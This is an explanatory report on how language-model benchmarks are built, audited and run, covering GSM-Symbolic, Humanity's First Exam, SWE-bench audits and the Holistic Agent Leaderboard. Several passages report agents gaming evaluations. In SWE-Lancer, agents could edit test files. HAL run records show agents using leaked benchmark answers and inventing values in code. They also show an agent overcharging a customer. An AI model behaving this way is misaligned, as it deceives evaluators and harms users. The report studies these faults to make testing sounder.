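### What a drop in score can mean

A system that can solve a problem should still solve it when the names, wording or order of facts change. If its score falls by more than chance would explain, the system probably depends on the wording it saw in training.

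The effect of changing the numbers is harder to interpret, because the arithmetic may change even though the reasoning stays the same. Lena's question requires carrying in both additions and borrowing in the subtraction, while Omar's requires neither. A model could therefore set up both calculations equally well and still get Lena's wrong more often.

Extra clauses make a question harder by adding steps. One GSM-Symbolic question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. Without the price cut, the answer is $36 and takes one multiplication. With a second cut, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. If a system's score falls as clauses are added, the drop shows roughly how long a problem the system can handle. It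 is poor evidence of memorisation, since people also make more mistakes on longer problems.

Testers can also add an irrelevant statement to a question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. If the added statement really is irrelevant, a drop in scores on such questions suggests that a system can't tell which facts matter.

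### The 2024 results and the objections to them

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 versions from each template, which gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. They then repeated the exercise with added clauses and with irrelevant statements. These are four of the models' scores, in per cent:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
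|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it. Scores also varied from one parallel test to another, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were copying steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

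*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, showed that chance could explain the variation between tests. Phi-3.5-mini solved 82.1% of questions on average. If a model has that chance of solving each question, its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, compared with the 3.4 observed.

The same analysis found that the published version of the toy template can never produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls, because it allows 100 to 500 toys in total and 85 to 200 balls. The critics proposed the smaller ranges used above. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, however, the estimated gap was under one point.

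In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole dataset of 100 templates. They also retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical analysis that allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change, and for four of those the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

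Długosz and colleagues then changed how the eight models had to answer. Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on the variants when it explained its steps in words, but not when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. This suggests that phi-2 understood the problems but miscalculated. They found just two models whose drop they could explain only by patterns learned in training.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported significant drops for most models, using a test that treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. They concede that the drops are not significant if that score is also treated as an estimate. The critics are right to treat it as one, because a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. But the critics' result doesn't show that the other twelve models were unaffected, because with only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can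 easily fail to reach significance.

### Letting a model write the new items

The largest drops came from the irrelevant statements, which new names and numbers cannot supply. Someone has to write them. Testers can give a language model a few seed examples and ask it for more, a process sometimes called bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, used this method because Apple had not released its own set of irrelevant statements. Claude Opus 4.6 was given three published examples and instructions to avoid ambiguity, and wrote a statement for each of 1,000 questions. Removing malformed results left 945. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was truly irrelevant, and passed only 117.

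That is a rejection rate of 88%, so a tester who wanted 1,000 clean items would have to generate about 8,500. One rejected statement said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the points total. The error rate is uncertain, because Opus 4.6 also audited the set and passed 36%, and the two models agreed only weakly about which statements were sound.

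On the full set, GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like those of 2024. On the audited questions, the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 points, none distinguishable from zero. The replicators conclude that the models were reasonably treating the extra facts as relevant. This is convincing for the basketball question but less so for the kiwi question, since small kiwis still count toward the total. A strict audit may also remove the most tempting distractors along with the ambiguous ones, which would make the remaining questions easier. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that 2026 models' accuracy drops sharply whenever a question contains a stray fact.

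Changing a question's details may lower scores less in English than in some other languages. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes MGSM-Pro, a dataset that applies the template method in nine languages. Changing the digits caused scores to drop sharply in many of the languages for which little text is available.

Templates also multiply the harm from a wrong answer key, because one mistaken formula spoils every version of a question. Mirzadeh and colleagues had people re-examine any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This would catch a wrong key that matched no model's answer, but it would miss one that contained a common mistake. If the key for the kiwi question had been 185, the answers from o1-mini and Llama-3-8B would have matched it, and the question would not have been re-examined.

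### Average accuracy and consistency

Variants also let researchers measure consistency. Suppose a system gets 90% of questions right and its errors are independent. Its chance of solving all ten versions of a question is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To solve all ten 90% of the time, it would need to get almost 99% of single questions right.

The average alone does not determine this figure. A second system might solve every version of 90% of the questions and no version of the rest, so that it averages 90% and also completes 90% of the sets. A third might fail exactly one of the ten versions of every question, so that it averages 90% but never completes a set. A firm could use the second system by not giving it the tasks it always fails. The first would be much harder to use, because its mistakes could turn up on any task.

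### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts that should be easy for people, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same skill and, in principle, the same difficulty. The prompts in 79 of the families include an image.

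Each model attempts every prompt six times, without tools. For each prompt, the scorers calculate the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct. They multiply these chances across the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct attempts out of 16. If a model is right five times out of six on one prompt, only 5 of the 15 possible draws of four avoid the mistake, so the prompt scores 33%. If the model is perfect on the other three prompts, the family also scores 33%, even though the model was right in 23 of its 24 attempts.

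The table gives results for five of the 18 models, in per cent. The last column is what the single-attempt score would imply if all 16 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts right | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
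| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | under 1 |

Astra and Opus are less than 7 points apart on single attempts but more than 29 apart on complete families. Part of Opus's shortfall comes from refusals. If the scorers had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, Opus would have reached 67.4%.

All five models did better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on particular prompts. The errors cluster much less by family. Among the twelve best models, a family with any mistakes usually had them on only one of its four prompts. Kelly and colleagues infer that models rarely lack the ability and instead fail to use it reliably. They support this by noting that nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. That is easy to do on a counting question, where a model that is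 often off by one will sometimes give the right number.

Some variants may also be harder than their makers intended. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 errors on the other three prompts combined. The family had passed a manual check for consistent logic. The human volunteers attempted only the seed questions, so nobody knows whether people would also find that variant hard.

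The volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final set, below the single-attempt scores of the twelve best models on the full set. They made one attempt each, so there is no human score to compare with the models' score for 16 attempts. On a larger pool of seed questions, people did best on images and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, completed 93.3% of the mathematical families and 47.9% of the visual ones. More thinking time helped mainly with mathematics. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 on images.

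The problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected also persists to a small extent. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise.

In 251 families, at least three out of four volunteers could solve the seeds. An audit removed 115 of these families (46%) because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original task, even though experienced researchers had prepared the set with care.

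Google's Gemini also generated most of the images and graded all the answers, which could favour other Gemini models. The results show no obvious sign of this, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the visual families by a wide margin. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been right, but this check could not reveal wrong answers that Gemini had marked correct.

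The way the researchers selected prompts may matter more. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel failed it, and by the end the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models fail on the same kinds of prompts as their predecessors, this selection would put Google's and Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, and OpenAI's models do take first and second place. The selection also makes the scores a poor guide to how often a model fails on everyday requests, most of which would be easier for it.

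Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a public competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, alongside the benchmark. The competition lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still get wrong, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. New tasks of this kind could delay saturation, but they will have the same bias towards whatever current models get wrong. To guard against contamination, Google DeepMind has published only 28 of the 136 original families.

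## Checking tests without running them: audits of tasks, code and answer keys

Evaluators can use static analysis to find many faults like those in the discarded families of Humanity's First Exam before any system takes the test. Other faults appear only in a trial run, though the run can take very little compute. Scoring an empty answer, for example, requires running the scoring code but no AI system.

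| Question about the test | Static check | Trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task statement contain what a solver needs? | Compare the statement with the reference solution and the scoring code | Study the tasks that strong systems keep failing |
| Does the scoring code accept right answers and reject wrong ones? | Read the code and look for correct answers it would reject | Score an empty answer, the reference solution and some deliberately wrong answers |
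| Is the answer key right? | Have experts solve the question again | Re-examine questions on which strong systems disagree with the key |
| Do items overlap with training data or with each other? | Search for shared text and near-duplicates | See whether models can recite the items |

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned checks like these into a list for benchmarks that test agents. They start from two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete its tasks when, and only when, it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the scoring code reports success when, and only when, the agent has completed the task. A shortcut or a lenient scorer can raise scores, while an impossible task or a scorer that rejects good work can lower them.

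To write the list, they studied 17 agent benchmarks that AI companies had reported in model releases or that had won academic awards. Ten checks concern task validity, such as whether the software clears old data between tasks. Another 13 concern reporting, such as whether the makers publish the score of a trivial agent. The checks on outcome validity depend on the scoring method. For instance, if the scorer looks for a phrase in the agent's reply, the assessor checks whether the scorer would still accept the phrase with "not" in front of it.

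Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving a point for each check passed, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. These were some of the largest errors:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can alter the files that hold the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
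| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The scorer accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Live websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

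In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it scored 38%, beating an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A careful reader could have predicted this from the scoring rule, but scoring an empty answer makes it obvious. At most 38 points of an agent's score are unearned, since an agent that recognises the impossible requests deserves its marks for them.

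Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. For one type of attack, the scorer checked for a trace of an attempt but not whether the attempt had worked. Reading the scoring rule was enough to find this fault, which had raised scores by 32.5 points. Mock runs revealed a second fault when agents passed one kind of task suspiciously often.

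Applying the checklist takes judgement, and the paper applies it inconsistently. In its main text, the paper criticises WebArena for using a language model as a judge without checking the judge's accuracy, but in its detailed assessment it gives WebArena the point for that check. The paper also gave SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, full marks for task validity, but an audit of individual tasks that OpenAI published seven months later reached a very different conclusion.

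### Task statements and hidden tests

Experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks from real software projects and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of the 138.

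In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over unspecified details. One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the task statement never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task statement didn't describe. One statement describes a single bug, but its tests also require fixes for two others.

The checklist missed these faults partly because every task comes with a real repair that passes the tests, and Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that agents could solve the task. But a reference solution shows only that the tests accept one answer. To find out whether the tests accept other good answers, someone has to compare each task statement with its tests and think of different solutions.

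The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score of 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so some of the faulty tasks could be solved in practice. On one, its reasoning mentioned a feature that the tests required but the task statement omitted, which it apparently knew from the software's release notes. Solving a task this way is better evidence of contamination than of skill.

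An audit of failures also overlooks tests that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct repair. OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Models had already reached 80.3% on the public tasks, which would be impossible if none of the broken tasks could be passed. Some of the tests check too little, so incomplete repairs can pass.

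### Answer keys

A model's answer can differ from the key because the key is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere review six physics benchmarks in their own specialities. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference solution, 95 from the scorer and 19 from the model. In one case, the scorer gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

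Humanity's Last Exam has been corrected several times. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, its makers settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025, after paying the public to report errors. Ansari and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were still wrong. Ansari and colleagues' own review removed 86 of 202 physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the rise does not measure the effect of wrong answer keys alone.

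The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale AI, has also kept correcting a copy called HLE-Rolling. According to an update on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, researchers can move to it when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent further gains. The two organisations have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October and measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so Opus leads only on the knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis doesn't estimate how many answer keys are still wrong, so it is hard to know how much of the 32% that Opus lost is due to its own mistakes.

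Unpublished questions by specialists can have wrong answer keys too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several others, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were all correct. Each uncorrected key would have lowered its score by 2 percentage points.

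The researchers had also replaced formulas with numerical answers so that software could compare them reliably. But an automated review after the final runs found two prompts that did not specify which convention to use, and the researchers had to expand the answer key to accept the conventions that agents had chosen.

### How wrong keys cap a score and reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 4% of the answer keys are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will score 96%. If two strong systems are both marked wrong on all 40 faulty questions, their scores fall but their order stays the same. The order can change if one of them often gives the same wrong answer as the key, either because it makes the same mistake as the question's author or because the key was in its training data.

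| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 960 sound questions | 931 | 912 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 2 | 30 |
| **Reported score** | **93.3%** | **94.2%** |
| Truly correct answers, if the rest of the 40 are right | 969 | 922 |

X leads Y by 19 questions on the sound part of the test but trails by 28 on the faulty part, which gives Y the higher published score. X actually answered 96.9% of the questions correctly and Y 92.2%, so an evaluator who looked only at the published scores would choose the weaker system.

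Ansari and colleagues found that auditing PHYBench, a set of physics problems, changed the ranking of models. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three with 26.5%. After the researchers replaced the scorer and removed 13 of the 100 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol led with 90.2% to Gemini's 89.9%. The audit thus removed a 20-point gap and left the two models effectively tied, since the final lead amounts to one attempt out of 348.

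The correction method may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol a little. On PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only the questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong in an earlier run. A question with a wrong answer key that only Gemini had failed would have stayed in the test. An audit that starts from one system's failures will tend to favour that system, so reviewing a random sample of questions as well is fairer.

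### Overlap with training data and between items

The direct static check for contamination is to search a model's training data for the test's items. Outsiders rarely have access to that data, so they usually rely on trial runs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

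Test makers can also take precautions against leaks. Chandra and colleagues asked their experts not to publish the solutions in the near future. Many of the problems adapt a published calculation by changing its parameters, so nobody can guess the new answer from the old one. But some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out a leak.

Chandra and colleagues also ran the agents with and without web search. Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The agents evidently did not depend on search, and the researchers conclude that they have memorised much of the physics literature. Knowing the literature is part of a physicist's expertise, but it makes it harder to tell how much of each solution is new work.

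Scale AI used a similar comparison to remove easily searchable questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If a model answered a question correctly with search tools but not without them, people checked whether the answer was easy to find online.

Items that overlap with others in the same test are easier to find, because the evaluator has all the text. Near-copies give one question extra weight in the total score and make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

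### Automated checkers and false alarms

Language models now do much of this reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and software environment and has it look for contradictions. Much like the Reykjavik group's graph analysis of simulated tasks, BenchGuard works without running an agent. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it helped find 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, agents had to list drugs by chemical formula, but the scorer looked for their names.

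Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard with experts who had revised 17 of 50 biology tasks. Five models together found 20 of the experts' 24 issues for under $15, while the best single model found 13. The five also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' issues. Most were minor warnings or matters of scientific judgement, but 24 pointed to five clusters of likely faults that the experts had missed, so the share of unmatched findings is not a true false-alarm rate.

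In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an automated checker flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. People reviewed 56 of these findings and judged 73% fully correct, 18% partly correct and 9% false alarms. The reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the false alarm rate may differ on others.

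OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro performed similarly. It flagged 286 tasks. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200. So 13% or 30% of the flags were false alarms, depending on whose judgement one accepts. The filter also read the models' attempts, so it was not purely static.

On average across several benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' static check caught only 53% of the major problems that the same checker found when it could also read records of agents' runs. Static checks are weakest on faults that develop after release, such as changes to the websites used in OSWorld.

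Fault rates also differ between subjects, which can distort a battery's profile of a system's abilities. Wang and colleagues' checker flagged major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. If every flagged task rejected correct answers, a perfect system would score about 87% in mathematics and 58% in medicine, so faults in the tests alone would make its profile look jagged. The real distortion is probably smaller, since some findings are false alarms and some faults raise scores. But a low score in one domain is weak evidence of low ability until someone has audited that domain's tasks.

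### Whether a clean test measures the right ability

A test can pass every check above and still have poor construct validity. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* are clear and their corrected keys are probably sound, so Astra's 98% is good evidence that it can carry out difficult calculations, but much weaker evidence that it can do physics research. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to build a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when the first proves too hard.

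Ansari and colleagues saw a similar gap. Models scored nearly perfectly on most of the corrected benchmarks, but agents built on GPT models had not fully solved any of the open physics problems that the researchers gave them. Nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the benchmarks' code or answer keys.

Reading a test's items can provide some evidence of whether its scores reflect the intended ability. An evaluator may notice that a reasoning question depends mostly on an obscure fact, and raters can score every item for the abilities it requires, as in the ADeLe method. But to confirm that the scores reflect the intended ability, evaluators have to compare many systems' results across tests and on real work.

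## Running agents under one procedure: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and ARC-AGI-3

To compare agents across many tests, evaluators have to run them all the same way. This is harder with agents than with written questions, because the score depends on the harness as well as the model inside it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, ran nine models on nine existing benchmarks with shared software. ARC-AGI-3 started with one plain harness for every model, but its makers now publish results from two harnesses.

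### What a harness does

When a model plays a game on a screen, the harness sends it a prompt, a list of possible moves and a picture or text version of the screen. The model replies in text. The harness finds the move in the reply, makes it in the game, reads the new screen and assembles the next message. The model has no information about the game so far except what the harness passes on. The loop repeats until the game ends or the agent runs out of moves, time or money, and a separate program scores the result.

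Each step involves choices that can change the score. If the model names a move that doesn't exist, one harness may ask again while another counts a wasted turn. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness can delete the oldest messages or have the model summarise them. Suppose an agent learns on move 3 that a red switch opens a door. If the harness deletes old messages, the agent may have to rediscover this on move 80, but a good summary would keep it. Some harnesses also let the model run its own code, so it can calculate a route instead of working it out in words.

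An evaluator who changes the model and the harness at once therefore cannot tell which of them made the difference.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Earlier comparisons of agents often had this problem. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues chose nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Researchers had previously tested four or more of the project's models in the same harness on only two of these benchmarks.

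HAL separates the agent from the test. A developer supplies the agent as a program with one required function, which takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software creates an isolated environment for the task, copies in the files, starts the agent and enforces any time limit. It records every call to the model and its cost, scores the answer and deletes the environment. It can do this on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues used it to run 21,730 task attempts for a total of about $40,000.

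Shared software did not make the conditions identical. One company replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version came out and kept the old name, so results from before and after that day are not comparable. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different levels of numerical precision. When a company refused a request because an agent had sent too many, some agents failed without reporting an error, and the scorer recorded a wrong answer.

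### Plotting accuracy against cost

HAL plots each agent as a dot, with its cost along one axis and its accuracy along the other. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data, is a good example. These results come from Princeton University's *HAL* website and its pages on *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*:

| Harness | Model | Tasks solved | Cost |
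|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2% | $68 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | $66 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | $332 |
| CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 |
| CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | $169 |
| HAL's general-purpose harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | $127 |

The best agents form the Pareto frontier, a line along the edge of the plot. HAL draws it with straight segments because a user can reach any point between two agents, on average, by dividing tasks between them. HAL also counts doing nothing as an option, which solves 0% for $0. A user who gave three quarters of these tasks to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and skipped the rest would solve about 58% for $65. Sonnet 4 solves 47% for about the same money, so it falls below the frontier, even though no single agent in the table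 is both cheaper and more accurate.

In the 2025 study, the most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, reached it on seven. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so being there doesn't mean an agent is good enough for a job. But the plot helps a buyer see when a small gain in accuracy is expensive. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks, and o4-mini solved 27% for about a fifth of the cost.

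Because prices change quickly, HAL also plots accuracy against the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI, for example, had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, and on the frontier for accuracy and dollar cost on one.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper also compared lower and higher settings for reasoning effort, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. For Anthropic's models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. The abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Most agents also took each test only once, so chance could hide a modest gain. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, such as HAL's short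 version of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points.

In *Claw-Eval*, a later test suite, the effect of a larger reasoning budget depended on the model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how many general office and service tasks an agent completed on all three attempts. Raising the budget from low to high added 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4.

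### When a harness suits one model better

HAL had run CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, a harness with instructions written specially for the benchmark. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, it solved 35 at about half the cost. The HAL team reported the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini alerted them to it. Correcting scoring errors then raised the score with Claude Code to 95%.

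Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap of 16 tasks for Opus 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

A company's own harness does not always help this much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a person. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did little better with their makers' harnesses than with METR's own.

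These interactions make it hard to choose a harness for a broad battery. HAL's general-purpose harness did worse than the specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on the short version of SWE-bench. If evaluators use the general-purpose harness for every test, they will underestimate what the models can do. If they use a different specialised harness for each test, an agent's scores across the battery will partly reflect how good each harness is. A low score in web browsing, for instance, might come from a poor browser tool.

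### What the run records revealed

HAL keeps a complete record of each run. Kapoor and colleagues searched these records with Docent, a tool that has a language model look for behaviour matching a written description. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent came across a benchmark answer online, although some agents did not use it. On other tests, agents that could not run a paper's code sometimes invented plausible values and wrote them into the program.

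The records also showed that some failures are worse than others. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, one agent used the wrong payment method and charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget. An accuracy score counts this failure the same as giving up and doing nothing, which the customer would much prefer.

The official τ-bench harness gave models worked examples to imitate. Using Docent, the HAL team also discovered that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness and had to discard the scores.

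The frequency of a mistake in failed runs needs to be compared with its frequency in successful runs. On AssistantBench, agents broke an explicit instruction in 67% of their failed runs, but also in 45% of their successful ones. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, nearly every run included a tool-use error, whether or not the agent made progress. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether fixing a mistake would have made the run succeed. To find out, they would have to correct the mistake and restart the agent from that point.

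They also checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs by hand and found that Docent had flagged 87% to 100% of them correctly. This check gives little information about what Docent missed, because they did not search the unflagged runs by hand.

Claw-Eval scores agents using a record of their actions, logs from the services they used, and a snapshot of the files they left behind. If an agent takes a forbidden action, it scores zero for the task, however well it did the rest. Ye and colleagues found that grading without this evidence missed 44% of the safety violations that their full method detected.

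Princeton University encrypts the HAL run records it publishes so that web crawlers don't collect the test's answers for training data. It has stopped adding new models to the main leaderboard while it works on reliability. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures 15 agents on qualities such as consistency between runs and finds that their reliability has improved much less than their capability.

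### Run viewers, grids and Inspect

A cost plot helps with choosing an agent, but a developer who wants to improve one needs other displays. A run viewer lists an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order, so that the developer can find the first step that went wrong. A grid shows every task against every agent. Suppose that models M and N each attempt six tasks in two harnesses, P and Q:

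| Task | M in P | M in Q | N in P | N in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 3 | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| 4 | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| 5 | Failed | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| 6 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the grid, both models solve tasks 3 and 4 in P but not in Q, which may lack a tool that those tasks need. This effect of the harness is hard to see from M's totals, which are four tasks in P and three in Q. Task 6 may be broken, since neither model solved it in either harness. The developer can open the runs for these three tasks in the viewer instead of reading all 24.

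Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides much of this. A tester defines an evaluation with a dataset of items, a solver that prompts the model and runs its tools, and a scorer. The tester can measure the effect of a harness by replacing only the solver. Inspect runs several agents at a time in isolated environments and saves a log that the tester can read item by item in a viewer. Kapoor and colleagues compared it with HAL in 2025 and noted that it lacked cost comparisons and had limited tools for analysing logs.

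### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

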